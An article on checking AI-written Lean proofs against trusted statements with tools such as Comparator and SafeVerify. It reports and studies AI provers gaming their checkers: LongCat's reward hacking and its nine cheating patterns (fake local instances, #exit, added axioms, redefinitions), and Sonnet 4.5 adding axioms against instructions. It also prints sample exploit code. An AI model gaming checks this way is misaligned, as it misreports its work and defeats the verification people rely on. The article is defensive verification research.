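Comparator and SafeVerify compare terms exactly, without unfolding definitions, so two statements can mean the same thing and still count as different. Myers gave the example of instances, where Lean may find the same addition by a different route through the library's type classes if the imports differ, and that route is part of the term.

Eric Wieser pointed out in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a discussion Patel (2025) started, that even identical text can produce different terms. While elaborating a statement, Lean sometimes creates and names an auxiliary declaration, for example to take apart a pair written as `(x, y)`. If an earlier lemma in the submission already needed the same declaration, Lean reuses it, with a name derived from that lemma. The trusted file has no such lemma, so the names differ. Wieser had raised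 a case involving pairs a few weeks earlier, in reply to *Track checking function in Pantograph*, where Aniva (2025) described another tool that compares a proof with a specification.

By default, verify_proof avoids many of these rejections with a looser comparison, in which the kernel can unfold definitions on both sides before deciding whether two types match. If they match, a proof of one is also a proof of the other. The check still rejects the fake square root, because `hack.sqrt 4` unfolds to 4 and the real `√4` does not. AXLE's developers turned this option off for their test, to match the other two tools.

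Thomas Zhu said that his team still had a few false alarms when it checked the results of its AI prover, Seed-Prover, in this looser way, by unfolding definitions. Some came from putting `open Classical` at the top of a file, which activates an instance that treats every statement as decidable. An `if` in a theorem may then contain this instance instead of the usual one. The two instances always give the same answer, but Lean can't show this by unfolding definitions. His team inspected such cases by hand.

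One advantage of exact comparison is that it distinguishes `4` from `2 + 2`, while a looser comparison accepts either. This matters because, as Myers noted, a competition may require the answer as a plain number.

Wrongful rejections waste time, but they don't let anyone pass off a different theorem as the trusted one. Rute was willing to accept a few of them to avoid any wrongful acceptances. The submitter can often fix one by adding a short theorem that restates the trusted version and derives it from the original proof. This should take a line or two if the difference is harmless, but if the submitter redefined powers to fake Fermat's Last Theorem, it would require a proof of the real theorem.

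### Definitions left for the solver

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The trusted file then contains a definition for the solver to complete:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solver can define `large` as 38 and prove that 37 is less than 38. This changes a definition that the statement uses. Comparator is designed to prevent such changes, and in October 2025 it would have rejected the solution. The current version lets the user list such definitions by name. For those, it checks the type but lets the solver choose the body.

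That freedom is easy to abuse. Lean's documentation gives an example, shown here with shorter names:

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem decided : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The author of the problem wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, so `answer` should be `True` or `False`. But a solver can write this:

```lean
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis

theorem decided : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := Iff.rfl
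```

The theorem now means that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis holds. Comparator accepts it, because the type of `answer` is right and the proof is valid. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every completed definition, by a person if necessary.

Changing the type of `answer` to `Bool` wouldn't help, because Lean's axiom of choice lets an author define a Boolean that is true exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis holds, without knowing which value it has. For yes-or-no questions, it is better to omit the open definition and ask for a proof of either the statement or its negation. An option in verify_proof does this by also testing whether the submission disproves the trusted statement.

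Problems that ask for a number or a set are harder to check. If the question is which numbers have some property, the solver can define the answer as the set of all numbers with that property. Axiom Math doesn't try to rule this out, because what counts as a proper closed-form answer is "perhaps a philosophical question". Myers suggested that when the answer has one standard form, the judge could put the answer in the trusted file and tell solvers which form to use. This doesn't work when the answer has many legitimate forms, as in problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

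Lewis (2024), in *comparing declarations across environments*, describes a related problem with his program for grading students' Lean homework. Checking a theorem was easy, but for a definition the program had to decide whether the student's version was equivalent to his own, which no algorithm can do in every case. He planned to have a custom tactic try to prove the two equal.

SafeVerify lets the solver change any definition that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly. If the trusted file leaves `f` open and contains a finished definition `g` that calls `f`, the solver can also rewrite `g`, which the judge may have thought was fixed. To avoid this, Reservoir suggests making `g` take the function as an argument. Comparator doesn't have this problem because the user names the open definitions explicitly.

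### Writing the trusted file after the proof

All of this assumes a trusted statement exists, but often someone produces a long Lean project before anyone asks what it proves. Rute wanted a tool that would take the main theorem's name and extract a small file with the statement and the definitions it needs. A person could read that file, and Comparator could check it against the full project.

Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness" because Comparator always relies on the trusted file, and a file extracted from an untrusted project is not trusted. Rute replied that many reference statements would contain mistakes anyway and many proofs would never have had a reference statement, so extracting one afterwards might be the best anyone could do. For theorems that are easy to state, he proposed the safer alternative of writing the statement independently and using the existing proof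 to derive it.

Which of them is right seems to depend on whether anybody reads the extracted file. If the tool copies the fake `hack.sqrt` into it along with the theorem, both files contain the fake and Comparator accepts the pair. An automatic pipeline that treats this as a pass hasn't checked what the theorem means. But a reader has a page to inspect instead of thousands of lines, and Comparator guarantees that the page isn't missing anything that affects the statement. If the extraction leaves out the line that made `sqrt` mean `hack.sqrt`, the short file either fails to compile or states a different theorem, and the comparison fails.

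This protection requires the short file to import only trusted libraries, and no helper files from the project.

By December 2025, Rute was recommending the method to people like Alexeev, even if they had already compiled their proofs. He thought the strict rule against compiling first guards against attacks more sophisticated than AI systems at the time, or almost any Lean user, would attempt. AI systems have improved quickly since he wrote that, and setting up a fresh copy of the project on another machine takes little effort.

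Some projects now separate the statement from the proof from the start. In Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a model project for submissions to a registry of formal proofs, the submitter supplies a small `Challenge.lean` for readers to audit and keeps the full proof elsewhere. Readers still have to judge that file because the submitter wrote it. In Reservoir's *lean-eval*, a benchmark for Lean provers, the organizers supply both the trusted statement and the file that connects it to the solver's theorem. Solvers write only the proof and any helper files it needs.

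## How often AI provers alter the meaning of a statement

Lee, Rute and Diamond wrote their fake operators by hand to make a point. An AI prover could write the same lines without being asked, because of how developers train it.

### What the reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a prover writes many candidate proofs, a checker passes or fails each one, and training adjusts the model to write more like those that passed. If the checker only compiles the file and looks for a theorem with the right name, a genuine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earns the same reward as Lee's two-line power instance, which is far easier to find. When a theorem is too hard for the model, all its genuine attempts fail, and an attempt that happens to include a convenient `instance` line may be the only one rewarded. The same line also works on other theorems, which a real proof idea seldom does.

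In the discussion that Lee started, Number Eighteen worried that a training loop with billions of iterations could produce an "expert scammer", as one successful trick could lead to the next. Number Eighteen saw two defences, but thought the first, restricting in advance what the model may write, was impossible. The second was to build a verifier that the model cannot cheat.

GasStationManager (2025) argued more generally, in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and that training will then reward the model for using it. No error appears when this happens, because a broken checker reports success. Rute was more optimistic. He thought the code people have to trust could be small and heavily inspected, so that only something ingenious, such as a real kernel bug, would get through.

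A model trained with Comparator would get no reward for a fake power, but Comparator is slow, and Jannis Limperg had warned that processors sit idle during checking. At the 20 seconds per proof that Böving measured, checking a thousand proofs would take one processor core about five and a half hours. Rute pointed out that only files that compile need the slow check, so the average time per attempt is lower if most attempts fail. He still wanted a fast tool, because without one developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. He gave the example of a model that receives feedback that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel, and learns to switch the kernel off.

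### The jump at step 80

Something similar happened at the Chinese technology company Meituan when its LongCat team trained a prover with 560 billion parameters (*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, 2026). Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of the prover's proofs that passed jumped.

The team found that its checker, taken from existing open-source tools, tested only whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem was stated as given. The model could edit everything else in the file, including imports, `open` commands, definitions and instances. Provers need some of this freedom to write helper lemmas. But Rute had publicly shown in May 2025 how a local instance could make 1 + 0 = 0 provable, so the hole was already known and exploiting it required no ingenuity.

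The team then wrote a program that parses each Lean file into a syntax tree, compares it with the original problem and looks for signs of cheating. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. To measure the effect, the team had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another.

| Files that pass | Flawed reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
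|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also the check on the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

With the flawed reward, the model appeared to solve 98 per cent of the problems, but only 28 per cent of its files passed all three checks. The check on the target theorem removed four files, so almost all the cheating was elsewhere in the file, where a reader who looks only at the theorem would miss it.

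The repaired reward nearly doubled the number of files that passed every check, even though far fewer compiled. The compilation rate alone would have suggested that the repair had damaged the model. Checking only the files that compile also saves almost no work once a model has learned to make 98 per cent of its files compile, which weakens Rute's point about the work involved.

The syntax-tree check rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 remaining files. The team treats such files as fakes, but a strict syntax comparison could also reject files with harmless additions, and the paper doesn't separate these from the fakes.

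### Nine ways to cheat

The team sorted the cheating into nine patterns:

1. Proving a trivial theorem under the target theorem's name.
2. Writing `#exit` so that Lean ignores the rest of the file.
3. Declaring an axiom, or an `opaque` constant, that supplies what the proof lacks.
4. Using macros, notation or other syntax extensions to get around normal elaboration.
5. Marking code `unsafe` or `partial` to allow circular reasoning.
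6. Adding a contradictory assumption with `variable`.
7. Redefining a concept that the statement uses.
8. Adding a local instance.
9. Changing a definition that came with the problem.

The paper demonstrates each pattern on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for university students. The problem concerns a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S. The theorem says that S must then contain every positive integer. One line makes this easy:

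```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

Every number now "divides" every other. Since S has at least one member n, every positive integer counts as a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ and belongs to S. The theorem's text doesn't change, so a check on that text passes.

In another demonstration, the problem file defines a constant `year` as 2025, and the cheat redefines it as 15. The difference between `year`ⁿ and 15ⁿ then becomes 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ = 0, which every number divides.

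The LongCat team says it found these patterns by analysing benchmark problems and proofs from the model that had learned to cheat. Nobody had asked that model to redefine anything, so this is the best evidence so far that an AI system does so unprompted. But the evidence is limited, because the printed code consists of demonstrations, two of which assume the problem used a definition it doesn't contain. The paper also gives no count for each pattern, so redefinitions may account for only a handful of the 713 files that failed only the last check, and axioms or `#exit` for most of them.

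The entry on local instances also leaves it unclear what the model did, because its description is about supplying fake instances for types such as `False`, but its example changes divisibility. The model probably changed the meaning of some statements, but nobody can estimate how often from these figures.

### Coding agents and published provers

In December 2025, Patel tested the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, on problems from six Lean benchmarks. Patel counted the solutions that compiled without `sorry` and then ran SafeVerify on them.

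| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |
| Total | 371 | 332 |

About one in ten of the compiled solutions failed. According to Patel, most of these used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer through an extra axiom. Using it means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel, and people have exploited compiler bugs to prove `False` this way.

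The agents were not told to avoid the tactic, and many uses were innocent, such as calculating that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Others avoided the mathematics altogether. One Putnam problem asks for the number of pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} that meet a certain condition, and an agent had the computer try every pair. This would be unfair in the competition, but the agent did not change the statement.

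Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms after being told not to, so an instruction in the prompt can't replace a check. Patel reported no redefinitions but didn't publish a full breakdown of the 39 failures. A few of them could be theorems whose statements contained a new instance, which SafeVerify would reject.

Published solutions from Kimina-Prover, another model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a proof checker, gave similar results. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the model's solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and found that 11 used `native_decide` and all the others passed. This kind of training evidently doesn't always lead to altered statements, at least in the solutions that developers choose to publish.

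*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs left the statement unchanged but relied on a bug involving the tactic `apply?`. Lean reported success even though there was no actual proof and no properly checked theorem was added to the environment. lean4checker found no error because it only rechecks what is in the environment.

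Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to support such a broad claim, although Meituan's experience makes it more plausible. Rute noted that nobody had seen the model's reasoning for these proofs, and that the model may have "thought" `apply?` was a legitimate step.

The observed behaviour falls into these groups:

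| Kind | What AI systems did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | LongCat: changed concepts, supplied definitions and instances | No count |
| Altered statement | LongCat: trivial theorem under the same name, contradictory variables | No count, but only 4 of 1,003 compiling files failed the check on the target theorem |
| Added axiom | LongCat and Sonnet 4.5 | "Occasionally" for Sonnet, according to Patel |
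| Untrusted computation | Claude Code, Codex and Kimina: `native_decide` | Most of the 39 failures, and 11 Kimina solutions |
| Missing or circular proof | DeepSeek: `apply?`; LongCat: `#exit` and `unsafe` code | At least 3 DeepSeek proofs |

A prover can also prove the wrong theorem without changing the statement, if the benchmark misstates the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. Their automatic checks confirmed 398 serious faults, such as false theorems and contradictory hypotheses, but many of the versions share problems, so these figures don't give an error rate. One CombiBench problem required that a word have no period smaller than N, but its definition counted 0 as a period of every word. No word could meet this requirement, so a prover could use the contradiction to prove the theorem without showing anything about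 the intended problem.

### False theorems as traps

GasStationManager proposed adding some false statements to the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must have a flaw. A variant is to include both a statement and its negation and see whether the model proves both.

Testing a model with false statements as canaries should work well against crude substitutions. A model that has learned to redefine exponentiation so that every power equals 1 can also "prove" that 3² + 4² ≠ 5². Rute doubted that language models would even attempt obviously false statements, so the canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager warned that if developers discard every version of a model that falls for a canary, they may end up with one that cheats only on other statements.

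He also tried using language models to check proofs. In May 2025, he gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, one of the DeepSeek proofs that relied on `apply?`. Both identified the faulty line, but they also rejected a DeepSeek proof that had passed the proof checkers. Thomas Zhu found that, in the first proof, o3 had reported several errors that did not exist and Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but neither example tested whether a model would detect a fake operator.

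### What benchmarks let solvers add

Banning new definitions and instances from benchmark submissions would rule out many honest proofs. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, lets agents add definitions and helper lemmas. Each agent works in a disposable copy of a project, where it can read the trusted statements and the build settings. Only its submission file and an optional folder of helper files count towards the result, so the agent gains nothing by editing the trusted statements in its copy. Comparator then checks the submission against the original statements.

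Other benchmarks have similar rules. Under the announced rules of Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization, a solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator's tests, and readable code earns no marks. FormalQualBench supplies small files that each contain one unproved theorem and the definitions needed to state it. According to its Reservoir page, people should check all proofs with Comparator and landrun, the program that provides the sandbox.

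None of these benchmarks needs a ban on local instances to stop the divisibility trick, because Comparator rejects a submission if the new instance gets into the main theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest possible verification for training rewards too, keeping Lean up to date, and checking the axiom report. The axiom report alone would not have helped Meituan detect local instances, but comparing statements would have. That comparison no longer has to be slow, since AXLE's verify_proof would typically reject the false divisibility in about a second.
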